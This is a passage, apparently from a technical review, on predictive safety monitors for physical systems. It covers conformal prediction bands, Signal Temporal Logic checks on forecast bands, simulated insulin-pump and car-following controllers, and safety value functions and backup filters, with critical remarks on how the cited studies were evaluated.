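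Distrusting the model also differs from assuming the worst. At β = 0, the person is modelled as picking a random direction at every step, so after 16 steps their predicted position is typically about 4 steps from where they started. Someone walking steadily to an unlisted door would be 16 steps away. This may partly explain why the robot with a fixed low β also passed closer to people in the spill test.

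The method guarantees a limit on the probability of collision according to the model, and Fisac and colleagues set that limit at 1%. To save time, the robot checks only the riskiest moment of a plan. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the plan passes, although the probability of a collision at some point could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is optimistic and rely on the robot replanning as it gets new observations. The method also can't widen the forecast until the person has done something surprising, which may be too late if the first surprise is a step into the road.

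### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a band from the errors the predictor has made in the past. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual recipe. The designer collects N cases that the predictor did not see in training, called the calibration set, and records how far each forecast was from the truth. The designer then chooses a permitted miss rate α, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes error number

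k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". That error becomes the half-width of the band around every new forecast.

With N = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 22 mg/dL and the pump's new forecast is 88 mg/dL, the band runs from 66 to 110 mg/dL.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Suppose the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The probability that it is among the 95 smallest is therefore 95/100, and in all of those cases the true value lies inside the band. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, although a bad predictor gets a wide band because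 its past errors are large.

The recipe needs a minimum number of past cases. If k is larger than N, there is no error with that number, and the only safe width is infinite. A finite band therefore requires

(N + 1)(1 − α) ≤ N

which rearranges to

N ≥ 1/α − 1

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the same condition without rearranging it. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 past cases, 1% requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999. With only the minimum number of cases, the half-width is the largest error on record, so a single sensor glitch could determine it. A designer who wants both a very low miss rate and a sensible band needs considerably more data.

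The basic band has the same width for everyone. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to vary it by dividing each past error by the predictor's estimated uncertainty, such as the standard deviation from Monte Carlo dropout. If the 95th smallest ratio is 3.1, a patient whose dropout runs have a standard deviation of 4 mg/dL gets a band of ±12.4, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gets ±31. If the errors followed a bell curve and the standard deviations were accurate, the ratio would be close to 2, so the dropout estimates in this example were much too small and the conformal step corrected them. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) makes a similar correction by trying dropout bands of several widths on held-out data and keeping the one with the right coverage.

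A monitor usually needs the band to hold over the whole horizon. If each of a forecast's 20 time steps has its own 95% band, the guarantee allows a miss in every forecast, because 20 × 5% = 100%. One solution is to record only the largest error in each past forecast and apply the recipe to those errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this version for a car and a pedestrian. If the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian and the conformal half-width is 0.8 metres, its planned route must stay at least 1.8 metres from the pedestrian's predicted path.

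### Where the conformal guarantee stops

The 95% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, so the band from any particular set may cover somewhat more or less than 95% of new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the true coverage. For N = 99 and α = 0.05, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 40 gives a band that covers less than 90% of new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps the true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

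The guarantee also holds only on average across people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. A band that always contains the true value for group A and never for group B has 90% coverage. This matters for a safety monitor because dangerous cases are often rare. If 3% of pedestrians run into the road, a 95% band can miss every one of them and still meet its coverage target.

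*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar result for real patients, using forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease in two sets of study participants. The bands met their target overall, but they were too wide for patients who were easy to predict and too narrow for several high-risk groups, including carriers of a gene variant called APOE4. Adjusting the bands for each group restored coverage for most groups, but not for the rarest, some with fewer than 20 calibration cases, or for some very rare combinations of risk factors. This fits the arithmetic above, since each group needs enough cases of its own. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions.

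The argument also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so it fails under distribution shift. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Four reached the 90% coverage target on data from the original source. On different hospital records, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

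A monitor can try to correct its bands while it runs. In one common scheme with a 90% coverage target, each miss widens the band nine times as much as each success narrows it, so the width settles where about one forecast in ten misses. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested this kind of correction in a simulation of a robot among 20 pedestrians. They changed how the pedestrians moved, for example by sending streams of fast walkers across the robot's path. In the crossing streams, circular bands averaged 77% coverage a quarter of a second ahead and 73% half a second ahead, against a target of 90%. At one reported moment, coverage was 52%. Elliptical bands, which can stretch in the direction of the largest errors, raised the averages to 81% and 79% with less than half the area. The researchers also capped the size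 of the bands so that the robot could still move, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Even with the ellipses, the robot collided with someone in 21% of runs with crossing streams, compared with 2% in the conditions it was trained for.

These corrections respond only to misses that have already happened, and they control the average miss rate over time rather than the risk at any given moment. The robot's or car's own behaviour can also cause a shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't match what people do when the car accelerates.

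### Conformal bands in place of worst-case sets

The 2026 study by Thumm and colleagues uses conformal bands in a working safety filter. The filter keeps the SARA shield's rule that the robot moves only if it can still stop before touching anyone, but replaces the worst-case regions around the person with learned ones.

The predictor outputs an expected position and an uncertainty for each joint at 10 future time steps. For every joint and time step, Thumm and colleagues divided past prediction errors by the predicted uncertainties and took the 99.99th percentile of these ratios. Multiplying this value by the uncertainty of a new prediction gives the radius of a sphere around that joint. The shield then joins neighbouring spheres into rounded cylinders that enclose the arms, legs and trunk.

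The study compared four ways of setting the regions, using a public collection of recorded human movement. The first uses the 2 m/s speed limit. The next two are conformal. One of them uses a separate ratio for each joint and time step, and the other uses a single ratio large enough to cover the whole predicted movement. The last uses the network's uncertainty without adjusting it and assumes a bell curve.

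| Regions | Joint positions missed | Median volume | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, each joint and step | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, whole movement | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

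The last row shows why the conformal step is necessary. The network's own uncertainty estimate was also meant to give a 0.01% miss rate, but its actual rate was 68 times that. The main conformal method came much closer, at 0.016%, though this was still above the target.

In exchange, the robot gets more room, because the typical region is about half as wide in each direction as the worst-case one. Thumm and colleagues didn't measure how much faster this would let the robot work. In their trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

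The loss of certainty is easier to quantify. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures, meaning contact that the shield had ruled out, is roughly one in 120 years of continuous operation, compared with one in 700 years for worst-case regions. Both rates are below the limit that robots working beside people commonly have to meet, which is one failure in a million hours (about 114 years), but the standard also requires backup hardware, which this system lacks.

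The bound relies heavily on simulation. The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour. If every miss were dangerous, keeping failures below one per million hours would require a miss rate of about one in 900 billion checks, and therefore about 900 billion past cases. Most misses are harmless, however, because the robot is somewhere else. To estimate how many are dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. The result depends on their assumption that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone who works closely with the robot all day would face a higher risk.

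The human data are much more limited. The calibration errors came from half of one person's recordings, and the test used one other person, so the results provide little evidence about how coverage differs between people.

The conformal version that covers the whole movement deserves more attention than it gets in the study. Its median region was 40% smaller than the worst-case one, and its bound on dangerous failures was also lower. But its regions become very large when the prediction is uncertain. The 95th percentile was 6.4 m³, compared with 3.2 m³ for the worst-case method, so the robot would probably stop more often in those situations. A shield could compute both regions and use their overlap, since the person should be inside each of them, but the risk of missing the person could then be as high as the sum of the two methods' risks.

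Thumm and colleagues also added a detector for unfamiliar inputs, because the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them. When the detector rejects a camera image, the system uses its own earlier prediction of the person's pose instead. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the guarantee doesn't cover these substitutes either, because the calibration didn't include them. On the test recordings, the detector caught only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts. These recordings resembled the training data, so most of the failures probably came from ordinary variation in how people move, which the detector isn't designed to find.

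## Checking forecasts against a safety rule: glucose control and car-following in simulation

To act on a forecast band, a monitor also needs a precise safety rule and a way to check the band against it. Dong and colleagues built the full sequence, from the written rule to the changed insulin dose, and tested it on simulated diabetes patients and drivers. Because no real people took part, the study is better evidence that the parts work together than that they would protect anyone.

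### Writing the rule down

A program can't check "keep glucose above 70" until someone specifies when and for how long. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a notation for such rules. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). An STL rule starts from a comparison, such as glucose > 70, and adds an operator and a time window. "Always" requires the comparison to hold throughout the window, "eventually" requires it to hold at least once, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. A pump's rule for the next half hour could be

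always[0, 30 min] (glucose > 70)

The basic verdict is true or false, which makes it sensitive to small errors. Ma and colleagues counted the ten-hour stretches of air-quality records in which a pollution index stayed below a limit. Raising the limit from 50 to 51 increased the count from 2,807 to 2,895, so a one-point forecast error can change the verdict.

The robustness degree, which Dong and colleagues credit to Fainekos and Pappas (2009), replaces a true-or-false verdict with a number. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes it as how much noise can be added to a signal before the verdict changes. For the glucose rule, it is the lowest predicted value minus 70. The robustness degree is +6 for a forecast of 95, 82 and 76 mg/dL, and −6 for a forecast of 95, 82 and 64 mg/dL.

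### Checking a whole band

The original STL checks a single line. Ma and colleagues extended it to flowpipes in a version called STL-U (the U stands for uncertainty). An STL-U rule includes a confidence level, which sets the width of the band. A flowpipe strongly satisfies the "always above 70" rule if the whole band is above 70 at every time step, and weakly satisfies it if at least part of the band is above 70 at every step. Ma and colleagues recommend strong satisfaction for safety rules and weak satisfaction for softer aims, such as limiting energy use.

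They also show how to find the highest confidence level at which a forecast strongly satisfies a rule. In the dropout example in the previous section, the average forecast was 84 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The limit of 70 is 14 ÷ 9.3 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and about 87% of a bell curve lies within 1.5 standard deviations of its centre. The forecast therefore strongly satisfies "glucose > 70" at levels up to about 87%, but not at 95%.

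Their definition of the band gives a different answer because it divides the standard deviation by √N, where N is the number of dropout runs. With 30 runs, the 95% band is 84 ± 1.96 × 9.3/√30, or about 81 to 87, well above the limit. Dividing by √N gives the uncertainty in the average of the runs, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, rather than the range in which the patient's glucose is likely to fall. Dong and colleagues use 30 runs and a 95% level, but they don't give a formula for the width or report how often the true glucose stayed inside the band. Their 95% therefore sets the band's width and may be far from the actual coverage.

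Dong and colleagues' main addition is to calculate a robustness degree for a flowpipe. The result is an interval that runs from the worst case in the band to the best case. For the rule "glucose > 70", the monitor subtracts 70 from both ends of the band at each time step. For "always", it then takes the smallest of the lower ends and the smallest of the upper ends. In their example, glucose is falling and the band is 60 to 80 mg/dL at one step and 40 to 65 at a later one:

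band [60, 80] → [60 − 70, 80 − 70] = [−10, +10]

band [40, 65] → [40 − 70, 65 − 70] = [−30, −5]

always → [min(−10, −30), min(+10, −5)] = [−30, −5]

In the worst case, glucose falls 30 mg/dL below the limit, and even in the best case it falls 5 below. If the forecast had stopped at the band of 60 to 80, the interval would have been [−10, +10], and glucose might or might not have stayed above the limit. For "eventually", the monitor takes the largest values instead of the smallest, so these two bands would give [−10, +10].

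Dong and colleagues proved that the interval is consistent with the earlier verdicts. If its lower end is above zero, the forecast strongly satisfies the rule, and if its upper end is zero or below, the forecast doesn't even weakly satisfy it. *pacSTL* (2025) builds on a related interval logic and treats an interval that spans zero as a third verdict, neither true nor false. The computation required grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast.

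The best case can be too optimistic when a rule has two limits. Suppose glucose must stay between 70 and 180 and the band is 60 to 190. The distance above 70 ranges from −10 to +120, and so does the distance below 180, so the monitor returns [−10, +120]. But no single glucose level is 120 away from both limits. The best level is 125, which is 55 from each. The worst case doesn't have this problem, and the insulin controller uses only the worst case.

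### Choosing dropout settings by their effect on the verdict

The forecasts come from a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of measurements in order. It takes the past 30 minutes of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, plus the time of day and some risk scores, and forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes in ten steps. Dong and colleagues trained separate networks for adults, adolescents and children, each on 70 days of data from 10 virtual patients. They tested each network on later days from the same 10 patients, so the results don't show how well it would work for a new patient.

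The width of the band depends on the type of Monte Carlo dropout and the share of the network's connections it leaves on. If designers choose the setting whose band most often contains the true values, they tend to get very wide bands. Ma and colleagues therefore also scored each setting on whether the verdict for the forecast matched the verdict for what happened. On recorded air-quality data, this raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 0.65 with the best of the usual criteria to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1. On traffic data, it raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.68.

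Dong and colleagues' criterion also considers how far the forecast is from the limit:

loss = −β × margin + (1 − β) × miss

The margin is the lower end of the robustness interval if the true glucose obeyed the rule, and minus the upper end if it broke the rule. A large margin therefore means the forecast was right by a long way, even at the less favourable end of the band. The miss is the distance by which the true values lie outside the band, added up over all the steps. Dong and colleagues set β to 0.5 and chose the dropout setting with the lowest loss. For adults, that setting randomly keeps 80% of the connections.

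Suppose the rule is "always above 70" and the true values at two steps are 85 and 78 mg/dL. Three dropout settings might give these results:

| Bands at the two steps | Margin | Miss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–102 and 60–98 | −10 | 0 | +5 |
| 82–90 and 74–84 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| 84–88 and 80–82 | +10 | 2 | −4 |

The loss penalises the widest bands, as intended, because they would cause a false alarm. But it is lowest for the narrowest bands, even though the true value of 78 is outside the band of 80 to 82. With that setting, the forecast's worst case is 10 above the limit, while the true value is only 8 above it.

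This preference doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If every band narrows by 1 mg/dL at each end, the margin improves by 1, and the miss grows by 1 for each step where the true value is already outside the band. At β = 0.5 the two count equally, so narrowing the bands helps until about one step per forecast lies outside, which is one in ten for a ten-step forecast, whatever confidence level the rule specifies. The designer can only choose among the available dropout settings, so the rate could be higher or lower. A smaller β would put more weight on keeping the true values inside the band.

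### From the interval to an insulin dose

The simulator's standard controller delivers background insulin at a constant rate that depends on body weight, plus a dose with each meal. Dong and colleagues added a layer that changes the background rate according to the worst case in the forecast:

| Worst case in the forecast | Background insulin |
|---|---|
| Glucose below 50 mg/dL | None |
| Between 50 and 70 | 80% of the normal rate |
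| Between 180 and 250 | 120% |
| Above 250 | 150% |

A glucose level of 50 corresponds to a robustness degree of −20 for the rule "always above 70". In the worked example, the interval [−30, −5] would therefore stop the background insulin. If the band is so wide that glucose could go either too low or too high, the rules for low glucose take priority.

Because only the worst case counts, the width of the band can change the dose even when the average forecast stays the same. If the average forecast is 80 mg/dL and the band extends 8 either way, the worst case is 72 and the patient gets the normal rate. If the band extends 15, the worst case is 65 and the rate drops to 80%. If it extends 31, the worst case is 49 and the insulin stops. Reducing the dose as the band widens is sensible if the width reflects real uncertainty about the patient, but as shown above, the width also depends on the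 dropout setting and the loss.

The new controller also changes the timing of mealtime doses. The standard controller gives the dose when the patient eats. The new one can give it up to 45 minutes earlier, as soon as the current glucose and the worst case in the forecast are both above 70. If that doesn't happen before the meal, it gives the dose at the meal. It therefore needs the time and size of the meal in advance, which are easy to provide in a simulator but harder in daily life. The published rules include no step for a meal that is late or never happens.

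### How early and how accurate the alerts were

To test the alerts, Dong and colleagues compared their monitor with one that used the same network but checked only the average forecast. They scored accuracy with a version of the F1 score, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

Here, TP (true positives) is the number of cases in which glucose obeyed the rule and the monitor predicted that it would. In most safety research, TP would be the number of hazards that the monitor caught. FP is the number of missed hazards, and FN is the number of false alarms. The formula doesn't include the hazards that the monitor correctly predicted.

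As a result, a monitor that never alerts can get a high score. Violations occur in 23% of the adolescent data, so such a monitor would be right in about 77 of 100 cases, miss 23 hazards, and score 77 / (77 + 11.5) = 0.87. The last column of the table gives this score for each group, assuming that the test days had the same share of violations as the full data.

| Virtual patients | Lead time, average only | Lead time, whole band | F1, average only | F1, whole band | F1, no alerts ever |
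|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The result for adults is strong. For children, the monitor is about as accurate as its baseline and alerts eight minutes earlier. For adolescents, it is less accurate than the baseline. Dong and colleagues suggest that adolescents are harder to predict because their glucose varies more. A monitor that never alerted would probably have scored higher than both monitors for this group, but it would not make adolescents safer, so the comparison mainly shows that this score is a poor measure of safety.

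A score that counts events would be more useful to patients. *Forecasting of Glucose Levels and Hypoglycemic Events* counts an alarm as correct if it comes between 5 and 45 minutes before glucose drops below 70, and as false if no such drop follows within 40 minutes. A patient can work out from these counts how many low-glucose episodes the monitor would catch and how often it would give a false alarm.

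For adults, checking the average forecast gave 1.2 minutes of warning, less than one 3-minute step, although the forecast covers 30 minutes. The average forecast must therefore have rarely crossed a limit before the patient's glucose did, so this baseline was close to a reactive monitor. The gain of almost 22 minutes would be smaller against a better predictor. For children, whose baseline already gave 10.6 minutes of warning, the gain was much smaller.

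A plain safety margin might also have closed much of the gap. If the band always extended 10 mg/dL below the average, checking its lower edge against 70 would be the same as checking the average against 80. The band improves on a margin only if it gets wider when the forecast is less reliable. Dong and colleagues didn't test the average forecast with a margin, so their results don't show whether estimating uncertainty helped. Margins like this are already familiar to patients. In *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance with a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System's Predictive Low Glucose*, Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019) studied people who had set their sensor's low-glucose alert at either 70 or 80.

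Frequent false alarms can also lengthen the lead time, since a monitor that alerts constantly always alerts early. *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning* reports an average lead time of 17.5 minutes for its predictor, but notes that comparisons are difficult without detection and false-alarm rates. Constant alerting would give an F1 score of zero, so it can't explain the adult result. The 23.1-minute lead time for adolescents is less convincing because accuracy fell at the same time.

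### Seven simulated days with the new controller

The alert tests used stored data, so the monitor could not affect the patient. Dong and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test, in which the interventions change what happens next. They simulated all 30 virtual patients for seven days, once with the standard controller and once with the new one.

| Virtual patients | Time between 70 and 180 | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | p-value for the change in hazards |
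|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90.9% → 96.3% | 4.8% → 2.4% | 4.3% → 1.3% | 0.01 |
| Adolescents | 80.9% → 85.2% | 4.2% → 3.3% | 14.9% → 11.5% | 0.09 |
| Children | 63.6% → 74.8% | 29.4% → 19.3% | 7.0% → 5.9% | 0.33 |

Time in range rose significantly in all three groups, by 1.3 hours a day for adults, 1 hour for adolescents and 2.7 hours for children. The average number of hazards, meaning separate episodes of low or high glucose, fell in every group, but the fall was statistically significant only for adults. With 10 patients per group, the test could easily miss a real effect. The children's episodes may also have mostly become shorter, which would add time in range without reducing the count.

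The standard controller was a weak baseline, at least for children. It left the virtual children below 70 mg/dL for 29.4% of the time, or about seven hours a day. A child whose glucose is low for that long is getting too much insulin, and a lower fixed dose would help without any forecast. Even with the new controller, the virtual children spent more than four and a half hours a day below 70 mg/dL.

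The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from prediction. The standard controller never changes the background rate, even when glucose is already below 70, so a reactive pump that stopped at 70 or 80 might have achieved part of the gain. The earlier mealtime doses could account for another part, since a mealtime dose works better when given shortly before eating. None of the simulations tested a reactive pump, or early doses without a forecast. None ran the controller on the average forecast alone either, so the closed-loop results don't show whether using the band helped.

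Ma and colleagues' earlier study did make that last comparison, in a simulated New York with ten automated city services. When a service requested an action, such as redirecting traffic past a school, the monitor forecast the effect on noise, pollution and traffic, and the control centre could refuse the request. Over 30 simulated days, the average air-quality index (lower is better) was 68 with no monitor, 57 with a single-line forecast and 43 with a flowpipe. The average wait for emergency vehicles was 20, 14 and 10 seconds, respectively. Noise fell from 73 decibels with no monitor to 49 with the single-line forecast and 48 with the flowpipe. The flowpipe therefore seems to have further improved air quality and emergency waits but barely changed noise, although the two forecasts also came from different networks.

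The same study reports that the monitor using the single-line forecast predicted 267 violations and the one using the flowpipe predicted 189. Feng lists the number without a monitor as "undetected". Ma and colleagues attribute the flowpipe monitor's lower count to fewer false alarms, but missed violations would lower it too.

A more accurate forecaster can also lead to worse decisions. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) compared a recurrent network with the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin delivery system, on 10 virtual adults in an open-source version of the same simulator. On ordinary test data, the network's typical error at 30 minutes was 11.6 mg/dL, against 18.5 for Loop. Lee and colleagues then used each forecaster to choose mealtime doses, by trying 50 random doses and picking the one with the safest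 predicted outcome. The patients' glucose was in range 77% of the time with the network and 86% with Loop.

The network failed because patients normally take more insulin with larger meals, so its training data rarely included a large dose with a small meal. It couldn't learn the separate effects of food and insulin, and in some tests it predicted that insulin would raise glucose. Its four-hour forecasts were typically off by 23 mg/dL for familiar combinations of food and insulin but by 63 mg/dL for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's were off by about 50 mg/dL for both.

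Dong and colleagues' controller is less exposed to this problem because it uses the forecast as an alarm and doesn't compare possible doses. But giving a mealtime dose up to 45 minutes early creates periods with a lot of insulin and no food. If the network was trained on data from the standard controller, which doses at the meal, it would have had few such periods to learn from. Time in range still rose in the simulation, so any resulting forecast errors didn't cancel out the benefits there.

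The virtual patients also leave out much of what makes real ones unpredictable, so their glucose is easier to forecast. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, US regulators approved the simulator in 2008 as a replacement for animal trials. That is a lower standard than replacing human trials. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator doesn't model exercise, which affects blood glucose. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, versions before 2017 also ignored changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. Dong and colleagues cite a 2014 description of the simulator.

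### Car-following

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on simulated driving, in an appendix to the longer version of their paper. One car follows another along a straight road, and the safety rule requires the following car's acceleration to always stay between −6 and +6 m/s². Breaking the rule means braking or accelerating harshly, not hitting anything. The drivers were two programs from the simulator, one cautious and one aggressive, and each broke the rule in about 82% of five-second stretches. Both drove so jerkily that there was a lot of room for improvement.

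The network used three seconds of data to forecast the next two. When the monitor checked the whole band, its average lead time was 1.7 seconds for the cautious driver and 1.5 for the aggressive one, compared with 0.13 and 0.45 when it checked only the average. The F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.90, whereas a monitor that never raised an alert would score 0.30 on these data.

The closed-loop results look even better:

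| Simulated driver | Average number of hazards | Average following distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.88 → 0.51 | 14.5 → 20.0 m | 4.46 → 4.40 m/s |
| Aggressive | 4.18 → 0.52 | 12.6 → 20.3 m | 4.67 → 4.36 m/s |

But the new controller also limits the brake and the accelerator to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is fully pressed, even when the forecast passes the check. This cap alone might prevent most violations. If full braking slowed the car by 10 m/s² and deceleration were proportional to pedal position, the cap would limit deceleration to 6 m/s², the same limit as in the rule. A car with a capped accelerator would also tend to fall further behind the one in front, which could explain the longer following distance.

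The forecast affects the driving less often than the description suggests. The controller accepts a forecast if its robustness degree is above −3. The predicted band can therefore reach 9 m/s², close to the hardest braking that most cars can manage, before the controller does anything beyond applying the cap. When it does respond to predicted harsh braking, it sets the brake at most 17% above its average over the past half second. A simple smoothing filter with no forecast would also remove many sudden changes.

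The hazard count could also have fallen because the published algorithm sets the brake to zero below a minimum speed of 5, regardless of the forecast. The paper gives no unit for this speed, but if it is metres per second, the average speed in the test was below the minimum, and the car may have been unable to brake for much of the time. Harsh braking made up most of the original hazards, so this alone could have removed many of them.

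Dong and colleagues didn't run the simulation with the cap alone, or with the cap and smoothing but no forecast. The roughly 90% fall in hazards therefore combines the effects of several changes, and prediction could account for anywhere from almost none of it to most of it.

Fewer harsh manoeuvres might not mean fewer crashes either, because hard braking sometimes prevents them. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in about 11 metres, while one braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16. If a pedestrian were 13 metres ahead, a controller that never braked harder than 6 m/s² would hit them, but braking at 9 m/s² would stop the car in time. Dong and colleagues don't report collisions, so their results can't show whether the smoother driving was also safer.

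## Deciding when to intervene and what to do

When a monitor predicts that the safety rule will be broken, it can act at once or wait for better evidence. Dong and colleagues' insulin controller responds to the lower end of its robustness interval, while other monitors compare a probability with a threshold. In either case, the designer has to know how long the monitor can wait before it is too late for the fallback to work.

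### The last moment at which a fallback works

Like the car two feet from the wall, a machine can be past saving before it has broken any rule, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A safety value function measures how close a machine is to that point. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

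Here x is the current state, u is an action the machine could take, and f(x, u) is the state one step later. The margin g(x) is the machine's current distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and an obstacle. It is negative once the machine has failed.

V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it takes the best available action at every step. The "max" selects the best action, and the "min" takes the smallest margin over time, because reaching a safe position doesn't undo an earlier collision.

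The earlier car needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h when braking at 6 m/s². If a pedestrian is standing in its lane and braking is the best action, V is the distance to the pedestrian minus 16. At 30 metres, g is 30 and V is 14. If the driver continues for about a second, g falls to 16, which still looks comfortable, but V is now zero. At 10 metres, V is −6.

The safe set is all states in which V is at least zero. Outside it, neither an alert nor any other action can prevent the failure. Braking still reduces the impact speed, so the monitor should brake anyway, but a test shouldn't count this as a prevented collision.

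Because the driver takes one second to react, an alert has to come earlier than automatic braking. Between 30 and 16 metres, an alert is too late to prevent the collision, but automatic braking can still prevent it. The safe set therefore depends on the fallback. Suppose an insulin pump has already delivered enough insulin to lower a patient's glucose by another 35 mg/dL. Suspending delivery at 110 mg/dL keeps glucose above 70, but suspending it at 100 lets it fall to 65. At 100 the patient needs sugar, which a pump that can only stop insulin can't provide.

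The next state also depends on other people, so the designer must again choose between assuming the worst about them and forecasting what they will do. Oh and colleagues trained their racing filter against ordinary computer-controlled opponents. An opponent trying to crash could always swerve into the car beside it, so a filter designed for the worst case would never allow overtaking.

Calculating V exactly is practical only for simple machines, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Oh and colleagues, the best exact methods can handle about six variables. Their racing filter uses 133, including speed, tyre slip and distances to the track edge, so they trained a neural network to estimate V by trial and error. Training took more than three weeks. The software often drove the car into danger before a practice run began, for example by keeping the throttle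 down where it should have braked, because starting from a standstill on the track teaches the network little about near-failures. The safety guarantee holds only where the network's estimates are right.

### Relying on one known fallback

Many filters, including the SARA shield, rely on one known fallback instead of searching for the best action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these designs. Checking a single fallback is easier than calculating V, but the filter then counts a state as unsafe if only some other action, such as swerving, would work.

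A filter can also intervene when the machine's original plan was safe. In an earlier example, a car at 50 km/h was 25 metres from a pedestrian's path and would clear it after 2.1 seconds, while the pedestrian would arrive after 2.5. One design, called model predictive shielding, checks whether the car could continue for one more step and then brake safely. Just over 16 metres from the path, the car no longer could, because it would stop across the pedestrian's path. The filter therefore brakes hard, although the car would have passed before the pedestrian arrived.

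Another design, called gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. It finds that the car can drive past the crossing point and brake afterwards, so it doesn't intervene. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never intervenes in a state where model predictive shielding wouldn't, and it can also avoid intervening in some states where model predictive shielding would. But in this example it also relies on a two-second forecast of the pedestrian's movement. If the pedestrian walked at 1.7 m/s instead of 1.4, they would reach the car's path while the car was still in it, so hard braking at 16 metres looks excessive only if the forecast is accurate.

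When a person and a machine share the controls, the fallback may be to switch off the machine's assistance. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study filters that limit how much an autopilot helps, based on the pilot's workload. Faulty assistance changes the flight and therefore the measured workload, so the filter may keep allowing the faulty assistance. To avoid this, they simulate how the pilot would fly unaided and keep the real aircraft close to that path. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which an automatic system repeatedly intervened based on faulty sensor data, as a warning.

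The paper's evidence comes from simulations of an F-16 holding its pitch. The design always allows disengagement, on the assumption that the pilot is well trained and can fly safely alone. That assumption would have been fatal for the unconscious F-16 pilot described earlier.

### Taking over at the edge or easing in earlier

The simplest way to use V is as a last-resort filter. The filter passes the driver's action through while V is above zero and switches entirely to the fallback when V reaches zero. This gives the driver as much freedom as possible, but the interventions are abrupt and ignore what the driver was trying to do.

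A barrier-function filter limits how fast the safety value can fall. Let Q(x, u) be the smallest future margin if the machine takes action u now and the best available actions afterwards. In Oh and colleagues' version, the filter chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.7, each action may use up at most 30% of the remaining value. Inside the safe set, at least one action always qualifies, because the best action has Q = V, and V is at least γV when V isn't negative. The next state then also has a value of at least γV, so it is in the safe set too and the argument repeats. Outside the safe set, V is negative and γV is higher than V, so there may be no action that meets the condition.

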